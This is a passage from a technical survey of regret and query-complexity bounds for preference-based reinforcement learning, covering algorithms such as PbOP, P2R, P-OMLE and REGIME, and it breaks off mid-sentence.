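### Choosing policies under both kinds of uncertainty

The algorithm keeps the structure of the known-transition version. In each episode, the agent:

1. updates the estimated model and the estimated weights w̃ₜ;
2. keeps a policy π as a candidate if, for every rival π′, (φ̂ₜ(π) − φ̂ₜ(π′))·w̃ₜ + ĉₜ·ûₜ(π, π′) + Bₜ(π) + Bₜ(π′) ≥ 0;
3. picks the two candidates with the largest value of ĉₜ·ûₜ(π, π′) + 2Bₜ(π) + 2Bₜ(π′);
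4. runs each once and asks for a comparison.

The width ûₜ has the same formula as uₜ, but with estimated features throughout.

The bonuses in step 2 make the candidate set larger. Suppose the robot has tried the fast movement twice and the cup slipped both times. The estimated model predicts a slip every time, so without bonuses the brisk policy could drop out of the set, and the robot might never discover that it had been unlucky. The bonuses keep the policy in the set until the robot has enough evidence. The bonuses in step 3 then lead the robot to collect that evidence, even if it already knows exactly what the person thinks of slips.

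The multiplier ĉₜ must also be larger than before. The matrix used to compute the widths contains the estimated features of every past pair, including early pairs whose estimates were poor. Pacchiano and colleagues correct for this by adding to the multiplier twice the square root of the sum of the squared bonuses of all policies run so far. Each visit to a state-action pair contributes about 1/N to that sum, and 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows only logarithmically, so ĉₜ stays bounded up to logarithmic factors.

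(The published proof needs a repair. Its union bound counts A^S policies, which covers only those without memory, and it covers the possible weight vectors separately, which adds a term of order d to U. The covering argument over lists of S expected scores handles all policies and all weights together, and the rate stays the same.)

### The regret in two parts

By the same reasoning as in the last section, the shortfall of either chosen policy is at most a constant times the quantity that the agent maximized in step 3. Summing over episodes gives, up to constants and logarithms,

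Reg(T) ≤ ĉ_T·√(dT) + Σₜ [Bₜ(πₜ) + Bₜ(πₜ′)].

A state-action pair that the agent visits n times contributes about η√U · (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n) to the sum of bonuses, and the sum in parentheses is at most 2√n. There are SA pairs and about TH visits for each of the two policies, so the total is at most of order η√U · √(SATH). The bound gains another factor of H because the agent computes its bonuses in the estimated model but makes its visits in the real environment. The total bonus along a trajectory can be as large as 2ηH, and the agent can misjudge its average just as it can misjudge an average score.

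The abstract of the paper gives the final bound as

Õ((√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH)).

The first term, d√T, is the cost of learning the weights and was there before. The other three, H²√(dT), S√(dT) and √(SATH), come from not knowing the transitions. However, the theorem that the paper proves is weaker:

Õ(κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)·S√(AdT)).

The abstract omits three factors that appear in this theorem, namely κ, √(SA) in the H² term, and H^(3/2)√A in the S term. With S = 20, A = 5 and H = 10, the last two are 10 and about 71. The √d in the transition terms comes from ĉ_T, where past errors in the model multiply the uncertainty about the weights. The sum of bonuses alone would be smaller by a factor of √d.

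*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) extends the bounds for known and unknown transitions to an agent that uses comparisons to correct a designer's flawed reward, with slightly worse constants.

### Learning the transitions from demonstrations

Since the transitions don't depend on preferences, the agent can start learning them before it asks for any comparisons. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) give the agent n demonstrations by an expert. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, uses these to estimate both the transitions and the expert's policy. It then applies the selection rule above, but only to policies whose trajectory distributions are close to the expert's, where the permitted distance shrinks like 1/√n.

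Up to factors that don't depend on n or T, the regret bound is

√(T log(1 + T/n)) + √(T/(nγ)),

where γ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any state-action pair. For fixed T, the bound goes to zero as n grows. But the theorem assumes that the expert follows the best policy, so with unlimited demonstrations the agent could simply copy the expert and never ask anything. The first term also falls slowly. The factor √log(1 + T/n) is 0.83 when there are as many demonstrations as online episodes, and only reaches 0.1 when there are a hundred times as many. In simulated tasks, including continuous control, BRIDGE had lower regret than either imitation or online preference learning alone.

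### Measuring the size of a function class

A bound proportional to the number of states S is useless when there are a million states, so the agent needs a restricted class of possible models. Chen and colleagues allow any class of transition models and any class of preference functions. A preference function f(τ, τ′) gives the probability that the evaluator prefers τ to τ′, and must satisfy f(τ, τ′) + f(τ′, τ) = 1.

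The bound uses two measures of each class. The covering number N is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within 1/T. Its logarithm measures how much evidence it takes to tell the functions apart on inputs the agent has already seen. The eluder dimension, mentioned earlier for the PbTS algorithm, measures how often a new input can still give a result the agent did not expect.

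The exact definition starts with independence. An input x is α-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if the class contains two functions f and g with

√(Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²) ≤ α but f(x) − g(x) ≥ α.

The eluder dimension at scale α is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is α′-independent of those before it, for some fixed α′ ≥ α.

Suppose a robot can hold the cup in 1,000 ways and compares each grip with a standard one. The person is indifferent between the standard grip and all the others, except possibly one favourite that they always prefer. Only 1,001 functions can describe these preferences, and the logarithm of 1,001 is about 7. But if the first 600 grips don't include a favourite, the functions "no favourite" and "grip 601 is the favourite" agree on every comparison so far and differ by ½ on the next. The same is true at every stage, so the eluder dimension is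 1,000.

Suppose instead that the probability is linear in the differences in smoothness and speed between two handovers. Once the agent has accurate answers for one pair that differs only in smoothness and another that differs only in speed, it can predict the answer for every other pair. For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is at most of order d log(1/α), regardless of the number of trajectories.

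Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension for bandits in 2013, and *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) extended it to MDPs with rewards. Wu and Sun use a version of the dimension that sums absolute differences instead of squares, and it is never larger than the squared version.

### How PbOP works

Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), by Chen and colleagues, takes the same approach as Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm but uses confidence sets of functions instead of an ellipsoid of weights.

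To learn the preferences, the agent picks the function f̂ₜ in the class with the smallest total squared error on the answers so far. Its confidence set contains every function whose squared differences from f̂ₜ on the past comparisons sum to at most about 8 log(2TN/δ). The preference bonus of a pair (τ, τ′) is the largest difference between any two functions in the set on that pair.

The agent learns the transitions by value-targeted regression, a method from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (2020). It chooses a function V that assigns a number to each state, and fits the model to predict the average of V over the next state rather than fitting every transition probability. After each step, it compares the prediction with the observed value V(s′). When the agent receives rewards, V can be its current estimate of the reward it will collect starting from each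 state, so the model becomes accurate where that matters for planning.

An agent that sees only comparisons has no such estimate. For each pair (s, a), PbOP therefore takes V to be the function, with values between 0 and 1, whose expected value at the next state differs most between two models in its confidence set. If the chance of a slip is 0.1 in one model and 0.3 in another, setting V to 1 for states in which the cup has slipped and 0 elsewhere gives a difference of 0.2. The largest such difference is the pair's transition bonus, which equals the greatest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two models in the set. A trajectory's transition bonus is the sum of the bonuses at its steps.

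A policy is a candidate if its winning rate against every other policy in the estimated model, plus the preference bonus and both transition bonuses, is at least one half. The agent then runs the two candidates with the largest expected total of these three bonuses.

The main theorem bounds the sum of winning margins. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

Õ(√(d_P·H·T·log(N_P/δ)) + √(d_F·T·log(N_F/δ))),

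where d_P and N_P are the eluder dimension and covering number for the transition models, and d_F and N_F are those for the preference functions. Neither S nor A appears. The proof mirrors the one for the smaller problem, with the eluder dimension taking the place of the elliptical potential lemma. (One step treats the observed trajectories as samples from the estimated model, although they come from the real environment. Capping each trajectory's transition bonus at 1 allows a repair that costs only constant factors.) Nearly the same algorithm and bound apply when the evaluator labels single trajectories instead of comparing two.

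### Linear special cases

In a linear mixture model, the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a is ψ(s, a, s′)·θ, where the agent knows the features ψ but not the weights θ. For example, a manufacturer might have three simulators of the handover, for dry, wet and oily cups, and the real environment might be an unknown blend of them. The agent then has three weights to learn, even if there are infinitely many states.

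From here on, let d_P and d_F stand for the numbers of features. If the transitions follow a linear mixture model and the preference probabilities are linear in known features of the pair, the logarithm of each covering number is also proportional to the number of features, and the bound becomes

Õ(d_P√(HT) + d_F√T).

A lower bound in the same paper matches this except for √H and logarithmic factors.

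With a logistic link, the upper bound on the eluder dimension grows with the square of the ratio between the steepest and the flattest slope. The steepest slope is ¼, so this ratio is κ/4 and the preference part is of order κd_F√T. According to *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026), the eluder dimension of the whole class does increase with κ, so this growth is not just a weakness of the proof. That paper introduces a more local measure and shows that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as direct rewards in the one-step problem.

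### How the two results compare

| | Pacchiano and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | finitely many states, estimated from counts | any known class of models |
| Answers | Bradley-Terry, with scores linear in trajectory features | any known class of preference functions |
| Benchmark policy | highest average score | beats every other policy at least half the time |
| Regret | averaged score regret | sum of winning margins |
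| Preference part | κd√T | d_F√T, if linear |
| Transition part | H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)·S√(AdT) | d_P√(HT), if a linear mixture |

PbOP can represent preferences that no score explains. An evaluator might prefer a fast handover to a smooth one, a smooth one to a quiet one, and a quiet one to a fast one. Pacchiano and colleagues' model can't fit this cycle, but PbOP can handle it if its function class contains the right function and a benchmark policy still exists. When a score does exist, Pacchiano and colleagues' result bounds the loss in score, whereas PbOP can have low regret and still a poor average score. Even when each policy always produces the same trajectory, converting winning margins into scores adds another factor of κ, so the preference part of the bound becomes κ²d_F√T for a logistic link.

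PbOP's greater generality also makes its bound looser in small environments. An environment with no structure is a linear mixture with one parameter for each combination of state, action and next state, so d_P = S²A. The transition part of PbOP's bound then grows like S², compared with S in the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues.

### Two parts of very different sizes

The agent observes every transition in both of its runs, so with H = 10 it sees 18 transitions per episode, while the evaluator supplies one bit. But the agent may also have far more to learn about the environment than about the evaluator. With S = 20 and A = 5, the environment has 1,900 unknown transition probabilities, while the evaluator may have only d = 10 weights.

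Either part of the regret can therefore dominate. The bound of Pacchiano and colleagues hides a factor of WL in the transition terms. Including it gives the following multiples of √T for this example, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Largest score (WL) | κ | Preference part | Transition part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 51 | 3,800 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 220,000 | 38,000 |

Learning the environment accounts for almost the entire bound when scores are small, while most of the bound comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve when scores are large. Neither bound is reassuring in practice. In the first row, regret is at most 1 per episode, so it can't exceed T in total, but the bound is larger than T until T reaches about 15 million.

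Asking more questions reduces only the preference part. Chen and colleagues study an agent that runs n policies in each episode and asks about all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which makes sense in robotics if a new run costs more than a label. It picks the n candidates with the largest total bonus over all pairs. The sum of the winning margins against all n policies is at most

Õ(√(d_P·H·n·T·log(N_P/δ)) + √(d_F·T·log(N_F/δ))).

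A fair comparison with PbOP holds the total number of runs fixed. Ten runs give 5 answers if the agent compares them in separate pairs, and 45 if it compares every pair. Comparing every pair reduces the preference part by a factor of about √n for n runs, or roughly 3 here. The transition part stays the same because the agent has made no additional runs.

This calculation treats the 45 answers as separate evidence, each with its own noise. If the evaluator instead ranks the ten runs once and answers every question from that ranking, the answers together contain at most log₂(10!) ≈ 22 bits. Chen and colleagues leave ranking feedback to future work.

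Shi and colleagues send each pair to M evaluators instead. If the evaluators are accurate, the preference part falls as 1/√M, but the agent still has to learn the transitions no matter how many labels it collects. An agent that explores without requesting comparisons can keep the transition terms out of its query count.

### No efficient way to plan

Both algorithms limit the number of bad episodes, but they require a search that nobody knows how to do efficiently. Pacchiano and colleagues' agent still has to test every policy with memory against every other. Ordinary planning could maximize their transition bonus on its own, because the bonus is a sum over steps, but the agent has to maximize it together with the width ûₜ, which is not such a sum.

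PbOP requires more computation. For each pair of trajectories, it must find the two preference functions that disagree most, and for each state and action, it must find the largest disagreement over pairs of models and over all functions V. Chen and colleagues say their algorithm is computationally inefficient because the feedback depends on the whole history. Neither paper reports an experiment.

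Shi and colleagues compare every run with a fixed reference policy, which removes the search over pairs. Their agent has to find only the one policy with the highest optimistic estimate, but in general they assume that an optimization oracle can find it.

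## Can the problem be reduced to reinforcement learning with rewards?

Algorithms that learn from rewards don't have to search over pairs of policies, and some run quickly. If the agent could turn the evaluator's answers into rewards, it could use those algorithms unchanged. Wang and colleagues do this with a Preference-to-Reward (P2R) interface, a component between the learning algorithm and the evaluator. They conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than standard reinforcement learning.

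### From duels to ordinary bandits

The idea comes from dueling bandits. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) uses ordinary bandit algorithms, which choose one arm and receive its reward, to choose arms for comparisons. It assumes a linear link, so that if two arms have scores u and v between 0 and 1, the second wins with probability (1 + v − u)/2.

Their first method, Doubler, divides time into epochs of 2, 4, 8, … rounds. In each round, a bandit algorithm chooses the right-hand arm and receives a reward of 1 if that arm wins and 0 if it loses. The left-hand arm is a random draw from the right-hand arms of the previous epoch. This distribution stays the same for the whole epoch, so a right-hand arm with score v wins with probability (1 + v − ū)/2, where ū is the average score on the left. The bandit algorithm is therefore solving an ordinary bandit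 problem, in which the best arm is still the one with the highest score.

Suppose the bandit algorithm's regret over n rounds is at most B(n). In an epoch of n rounds, the right arms add at most B(n) to the averaged regret. The left arms have the same average regret per round as the right arms did in the previous epoch, which was half as long, so they add at most 2B(n/2). Summed over all epochs, these bounds grow like √T if B(n) grows like √n, and like log² T if B(n) grows like log n.

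A second method, MultiSBM, avoids the extra logarithm when there are finitely many arms. It runs a separate bandit algorithm for each possible left arm, and each round's right arm becomes the next round's left arm. The third method, Sparring, runs two bandit algorithms against each other and gives the winner a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Sparring had the lowest regret in all the experiments, but Ailon and colleagues could not prove a bound for it with fixed scores, because each algorithm's opponent keeps changing.

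Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, show that the expected preference regret of Sparring is exactly the average of the two algorithms' regrets, even if no scores explain the preferences. The two rewards in each round add up to 1. If each algorithm had instead played some arm k against the other's chosen arm, the expected rewards would have added up to the sum of k's winning probabilities against the two chosen arms. That sum exceeds 1 by twice the preference regret for the round. However, both algorithms must tolerate rewards whose averages shift over time. In experiments, *Tsallis-INF* (2018) found that two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, can have almost linear regret under such shifts.

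Doubler's argument would also work for trajectories if the link were linear. The average answer against a fixed opponent would then be a constant plus a multiple of the trajectory's score, so an algorithm that learns from one noisy score per episode could use the answers directly. The argument fails with a logistic link because the policy that wins most often may not have the highest average score. P2R therefore inverts the link to recover score differences before passing anything to the learning algorithm.

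### How the interface works

P2R starts with a class of candidate reward functions that contains the true one, and it must know the link function. It runs a random policy once and stores the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a reference. Every label it produces is an estimate of r(τ) − r(τ₀). When the learning algorithm, called the base algorithm here, requests a label for a trajectory τ, P2R does the following:

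1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. If all remaining candidates agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀) to within 2ε₀, it returns the value given by any one of them and asks nothing.
3. Otherwise, it asks the evaluator to compare τ with τ₀ m times. It returns the number x between −H and H for which σ(x) is closest to the fraction of comparisons that τ won.
4. After step 3, it discards every candidate whose squared errors on the labels bought so far add up to more than ε₀²/4.

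Suppose the score of a handover is a weighted sum of its smoothness and its speed, with unknown weights. The first trajectory is one unit smoother than the reference and equally fast. It wins 73% of its comparisons against the reference, so with a logistic link its label is log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99. The second is one unit faster than the reference and equally smooth, and wins 62%, so its label is 0.49. A third trajectory is half a unit better on both features. The first two labels imply that its label is about 0.74, and the remaining candidates differ by less than ε₀ on it, so P2R labels it without further comparisons.

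The evaluator is needed only when the earlier answers don't determine the value of what the robot does. This also limits how often training must wait for a person, since all m comparisons for a trajectory can be sent in one batch.

### Tolerating small errors in the labels

The labels are not exact, so the base algorithm must tolerate small errors. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy, in the same number of episodes, when every reward label is off by up to g(ε).

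This is easy to arrange in a tabular environment, which has few enough states to keep a separate entry for each. If the reward of each step is off by at most ε/(4H), the value of any policy is off by at most ε/4. If the base algorithm finds a policy within ε/2 of the best under these approximate rewards, that policy is within ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε of the best under the true ones. Asking for accuracy ε/2 instead of ε takes about four times as many episodes, which changes the bounds only by a constant factor.

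Any algorithm can also be made robust to small label errors by replacing each label r with 2H or −2H, chosen at random so that the average is r. If the algorithm uses C episodes, an error of 1/C in the labels hardly changes the probability of any sequence of these random rewards, so the algorithm fails at most about three times as often. But this only guarantees a tolerance of g(ε) = 1/C, and the number of questions grows like 1/g(ε)². For an algorithm that needs a million episodes, the bound would be at least a trillion questions. The reduction is therefore only useful for algorithms that tolerate much larger errors.

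### Why the number of questions is limited

The main theorem states that P2R, combined with a g(ε)-robust algorithm, finds an ε-optimal policy in the same number of episodes as that algorithm needs with rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, it asks at most

d²κ²/g(ε)²

questions, where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class, including the unknown constant r(τ₀). The proof sets ε₀ = g(ε)/2 and has three parts.

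First, P2R requests labels for at most d trajectories. It requests labels for a trajectory τ only if two remaining candidates differ by at least 2ε₀ on τ, so at least one of them is wrong there by ε₀ or more. That candidate nearly matches the truth on every trajectory already labeled, because P2R would otherwise have discarded it. The eluder dimension bounds the number of times this can happen by d.

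Second, the true reward function always stays among the candidates. The number m is large enough that each queried label is accurate to within ε₀/(4√d). The squared errors of d such labels then add up to at most ε₀²/16, well below the threshold for discarding a candidate. Inverting the link can multiply an error in the winning rate by κ, so this accuracy requires about dκ²/ε₀² comparisons per trajectory.

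Third, every label that P2R returns is within 2ε₀ = g(ε) of the true value. This follows from the choice of m when P2R queries comparisons for the label, and otherwise from the true reward function being one of the candidates that agree. The base algorithm tolerates errors of this size, so it returns an ε-optimal policy. Multiplying d trajectories by dκ²/ε₀² comparisons per trajectory gives the bound.

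For linear rewards, the unknown constant acts like one extra feature and raises the dimension by about one. For other classes, the increase could be much larger. The paper's general bound on the dimension including the constant is of order H·d₀^(3/2)/ε₀, where d₀ is the dimension without it. The number of questions depends on the square of the dimension including the constant.

### What the reduction saves

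The paper's tabular result uses single-step comparisons, in which the evaluator compares the immediate rewards of two state-action pairs. Each state-action pair has its own reward, so d is about SA. P2R needs about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²κ²/ε² questions when it uses the efficient algorithm UCBVI-BF as its base.

For H = 10, S = 20 and A = 4, the bounds are 80,000/ε² episodes and 640,000κ²/ε² questions, ignoring constants. With a Bradley-Terry evaluator, κ is at least 4, so the bound allows at least 128 questions per episode, whereas asking one question about every step would take only ten.

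Part of this excess comes from applying a general proof to a case with no structure. In a tabular environment, the label of one pair gives no information about another pair's label, so the sum of the errors doesn't need to be small. Labeling each pair once to within about ε/H is enough, which takes κ²H²/ε² comparisons per pair and 8,000κ²/ε² in total. Since the rewards of single steps differ by at most 1, κ is about 5.1, and the total is 2.6 comparisons per episode.

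P2R saves many more questions when the reward is far simpler than the environment. Suppose the person cares about only three features of each step, such as speed, tilt and distance from the hand. Then d is about 4, and the bound falls to 1,600κ²/ε², or about one question for every two episodes. If the environment has 2,000 states instead of 20, the agent needs a hundred times as many episodes but no more questions.

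In larger problems, the number of questions may depend on how complex the environment is. When the base algorithm is GOLF, a method for general function classes, its tolerance g(ε) shrinks as the environment becomes more complex. Complexity then affects the number of questions through g(ε), even though it doesn't appear explicitly in the theorem's formula.

### Building comparisons into the algorithm

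Wang and colleagues suspect that P2R asks too many questions because it treats the base algorithm as a black box. They therefore also modify a particular algorithm, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), which keeps every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one does. In their version, P-OMLE, each round goes as follows:

1. From the remaining reward functions r and transition models p, the agent picks the combination and the policy with the highest value of V(π) − r(τ₀).
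2. It runs this policy and asks the evaluator to compare the new trajectory with τ₀ once.
3. It discards reward functions that make the answers so far much less likely than the best candidate does, and treats transition models the same way.

The first step must subtract r(τ₀) because comparisons can't determine the overall level of the scores. Without the subtraction, an optimistic agent could choose a reward function that gives every trajectory a high score, and learn nothing from that choice.

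The regret proof follows from the same subtraction. The true model is among those that remain, so the predicted lead of the chosen policy over τ₀ is at least as large as the true lead of the best policy. The shortfall of the chosen policy is thus at most the amount by which the agent overestimates its lead. One part of this error comes from the transitions. The other concerns a difference between two scores, which is exactly what the evaluator's answers reveal. If the agent needs no extra policies to explore, the total shortfall of the policies it runs is of order

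H√(d_P·T·log|P|) + Hκ√(d·T·log|R|),

where |P| and |R| are the numbers of transition models and reward functions, and d_P measures the complexity of the transitions. The table converts this into a number of episodes and compares it with P2R, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors other than the sizes of the classes.

| Method | Evaluator compares | Episodes | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2R with UCBVI-BF | single steps | H³SA/ε² | H²S²A²κ²/ε² |
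| P2R with OMLE | trajectories | H²d_P log\|P\|/ε² + Hd/ε | d³κ²/ε² |
| P-OMLE | trajectories | H²d_P log\|P\|/ε² + H²dκ² log\|R\|/ε² | one per episode |

P-OMLE's bound is linear in d and P2R's is cubic, but the improvement is smaller for a linear reward with d features. In that case log|R| also grows like d, so the reward part of P-OMLE's bound is H²d²κ²/ε², which is below P2R's d³κ²/ε² only if d is larger than H². With ten features and ten steps, the published bound for P-OMLE is ten times the one for P2R. The extra H² is probably an artefact of the proof, because the standard eluder argument puts the factor H only on a term that doesn't grow with T. Without the H², P-OMLE's bound would be better by a factor of d.

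P-OMLE also queries the person in every episode, including those it needs only to learn the transitions. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of queries for learning the transitions as H²S²A/ε² in a tabular environment. For the small environment above, that is 160,000/ε² queries, however simple the person's preferences are. P2R would stop querying once its candidates agreed.

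### Ranking several trajectories at once

Both methods can use an evaluator who ranks K trajectories instead of comparing two. Wang and colleagues assume the Plackett-Luce model, which *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes as repeatedly choosing the best of the remaining items. Each item is chosen with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If three trajectories have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the best is ranked first with probability 0.51 and the second-best then comes next with probability 0.62, so the correct ranking has probability 0.32. With two trajectories, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

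In this model, comparisons between separate pairs within one ranking are independent. A ranking of ten trajectories therefore supplies five independent comparisons, if no trajectory appears in more than one of them. (Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to every pair in the ranking discards its joint structure, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* notes.)

P2R needs many comparisons of τ with τ₀, so the evaluator would rank K/2 copies of each at once. This divides the number of questions by about K, until a single ranking supplies all m comparisons. The same trick can shrink the reward part of P-OMLE's bound. But Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would rank identical copies independently, and suggest that the benefit may be an artefact of the model. Someone who prefers τ to τ₀ would presumably put all the copies of τ first, so the ranking would contain no more information than one comparison.

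### Are preferences really little harder than rewards?

Learning from comparisons can't be much easier than learning from rewards, at least for bandits with a linear link. Ailon and colleagues point out that a learner who sees rewards can simulate comparisons, so any dueling algorithm yields an ordinary bandit algorithm with at most twice the regret. The claim that learning from comparisons is also not much harder depends on conditions that are more difficult to meet.

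The doubt about identical copies applies to P2R even without rankings, because P2R asks the same question m times and treats the answers as independent. If d = 2, ε₀ = 0.05 and scores differ by at most 1, the constants in the proof make m about 7 million for a 1% chance of error per label. A person who remembers the question will give the same answer every time. The winning rate is then 0 or 1, and P2R assigns the most extreme label, −H or H, even if the two trajectories are almost equally good. Asking many people would help only if they all want the same thing and their answers differ because of random mistakes. P-OMLE avoids this problem because it asks only once about each new trajectory.

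Both methods also rely on knowing the link. Suppose P2R assumes a logistic link, but a trajectory that scores x more than another actually wins with probability ½ + 0.4x. One policy scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, another always scores 0.55, and the reference scores 0. The second policy is better because its average score is 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the first. A trajectory that scores 1 beats the reference 90% of the time, which the logistic link converts to a label of 2.20. A score of 0.55 wins 72% of the time and gets a label of 0.94, and a score of 0 gets a label of 0. The first policy's average label is 1.10, so the base algorithm chooses the worse policy, no matter how many questions P2R asks. The method of Zhang and Ying avoids such errors, and its convergence rate depends on the slope of the link at zero instead of its smallest slope. But it learns only which of two policies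 is better, so it has no rewards to pass to a standard algorithm.

Neither result bounds the regret over both policies in a comparison. P-OMLE compares each new trajectory with a reference from an arbitrary policy. It doesn't have to run that policy again, but the person still has to look at its poor result every time. If the reference is 0.5 below optimal and regret counts it in every comparison, it adds 0.25T to the regret. Kausik and colleagues prove that treating the pair as a single choice, the shortcut Pacchiano and colleagues warned against, always leads to regret proportional to T unless all policies are equally good. Their own reduction works for a broad class of optimistic algorithms, but it needs access to the algorithm's confidence sets. It combines these with Pacchiano and colleagues' rule for choosing a pair, so it still has to search over pairs of policies.

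Even if regret is counted only for the base algorithm's policies, keeping it low requires many questions. In a tabular environment with single-step comparisons, labels that are off by 2ε₀ can increase the regret in each episode by as much as 4Hε₀. To keep total regret near √T, ε₀ must be of order 1/√T, and the bound of d²κ²/ε₀² questions then grows in proportion to T. Wu and Sun found the same trade-off for posterior sampling.

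Most reward-based algorithms, including UCBVI-BF, need a reward for every step. The most important condition for using P2R with them is that the evaluator judges single steps by their immediate reward, ignoring what they lead to. A person watching a handover would have to say how good one small movement of the arm was in itself. If the evaluator compares whole trajectories instead, P2R produces only one number per episode, and the base algorithm must be able to learn from that. Score differences can then also be as large as H, which leads to the enormous values of κ that single-step comparisons avoid.

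OMLE can learn from one score per episode, but it has to search over all remaining models and policies. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives another algorithm for such scores, which works in large state spaces and extends to Bradley-Terry comparisons with equivalent statistical efficiency. It chooses reward and value functions together, because fitting a reward function first and then exploring with it can trap the agent in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the fit. P2R's labels are accurate, but they describe only whole trajectories, so the base algorithm still has to work out which steps earned the score. Chen, Jia and colleagues prove that learning from whole-trajectory scores can take exponentially more episodes than learning from per-step rewards. P2R therefore reduces trajectory comparisons to once-per-episode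 scores with little added difficulty, but it does not reduce them to ordinary per-step rewards.

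## Can exploration be finished before any question is asked?

P2R requests comparisons only when earlier answers leave a label open, but it does so during training, so the agent sometimes has to wait for a person. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) removes this wait with an algorithm, REGIME, that finishes exploring and then sends all its comparisons to the evaluators in one batch. The paper notes that developers already work in roughly this way. For InstructGPT and PEBBLE, a robot-learning method, most of the human labelling did not depend on later training steps. Engineers could run the handover robot for a week, give the recordings to many raters at once, and tune the learning software afterwards with no rater standing by.

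### Exploring without a reward

REGIME first learns the transitions through reward-free exploration, a framework from *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020). In the exploration phase, the agent collects trajectories without seeing any reward. In the planning phase, it is given a reward function and must compute an ε-optimal policy from the data it already has. The same data must work for every possible reward function.

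The algorithm of Jin and colleagues learns to reach each state the same way PEPS does. It keeps every policy it learns, runs policies chosen at random from this set, and records the transitions. No policy visits a state-action pair more than 2SAH times as often as this random mixture does, except in states too hard to reach to affect the result.

This takes about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, and Jin and colleagues prove that any such algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε². Learning with a known reward takes S times fewer episodes. To plan for one reward, the agent needs the average value of the next state after each action, which n samples give to within about 1/√n. To prepare for any reward, it needs the probabilities of all S possible next states, which n samples give with a total error of about √(S/n).

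In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) raise the lower bound to H³S²A/ε² when the transitions can differ from step to step, which matches the best existing algorithm. They also show that about H³SA/ε² episodes are enough, for small ε, if the reward comes from a small class fixed in advance. REGIME can't directly use this second result because it has to predict how every policy would behave, not just find a good policy for each possible reward.

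REGIME needs exploration to produce an estimated model whose distribution over next states differs from the true one by at most ε′ on average, under any policy and at any step. The model can therefore be inaccurate in states that no policy visits often. These errors add up along an episode, so the predicted distribution over states and actions at step h is off by at most hε′. If each step's features have length at most R and their weights have length at most B, the predicted score of a policy is off by an amount of order BRH²ε′. REGIME can use any algorithm that produces such a model, and these algorithms exist for small state spaces and for low-rank MDPs, where the transitions are linear in features that the agent must learn.

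### Choosing all the pairs in advance

Zhan and colleagues assume that the reward at each step is linear in d known features. The weights can differ between steps, so there are Hd weights to learn. Let φ̂(π) be the average features of policy π's trajectories according to the estimated model. After building the model, REGIME:

1. starts from the matrix Σ = λI and finds the two policies π and π′ with the largest width, √[(φ̂(π) − φ̂(π′))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̂(π) − φ̂(π′))];
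2. adds the outer product of their feature difference to Σ and repeats the search until it has N pairs;
3. runs both policies of every pair once in the real environment;
4. sends all N pairs of trajectories to the evaluators;
5. fits the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood, using the Bradley-Terry model;
6. returns the policy with the highest predicted score, φ̂(π)·θ̂.

The agent can do the first two steps inside its model because the widths depend on the chosen pairs, not the evaluator's answers. Pacchiano and colleagues use the same width, but their agent chooses only among policies that could still be the best. REGIME chooses among all policies because it has no answers yet to rule any out.

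The earlier example with the careful, brisk and jerky handovers shows the difference. With the same starting matrix, both algorithms first compare careful with jerky twice. The agent of Pacchiano and colleagues then drops jerky and compares careful with brisk. REGIME next compares brisk with jerky, the pair with the largest remaining width, 0.61. Jerky appears in all of REGIME's first nine pairs, and in a long batch the algorithm uses the three possible pairs about equally often. Each policy always produces the same trajectory, so the raters would see the same recordings repeatedly and, as with P2R, their answers might not be independent.

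### Why the environment drops out of the number of questions

Suppose first that the model is exact. The returned policy π̂ is the best one for the estimated weights, so its shortfall under the true weights θ⋆ satisfies

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ (φ(π⋆) − φ(π̂))·(θ⋆ − θ̂).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the final width of the pair π⋆ and π̂, multiplied by the error in θ̂ measured with Σ.

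Widths never increase as Σ grows, and REGIME always chose the widest pair available. The final width of any pair is therefore at most the average width of the N chosen pairs. The elliptical potential lemma limits that average to

√(2Hd log(1 + N/(Hd)) / N).

The agent doesn't need to know which policy is π⋆, because by the end of exploration no two policies differ much in any direction the batch doesn't cover.

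The error in θ̂ is of order (κ + HBR)√(Hd), up to logarithmic factors. The κ comes from noisy answers, and HBR from judging sampled trajectories instead of averages. Multiplying the two bounds shows that about

H²d²(κ² + H²B²R²)/ε²

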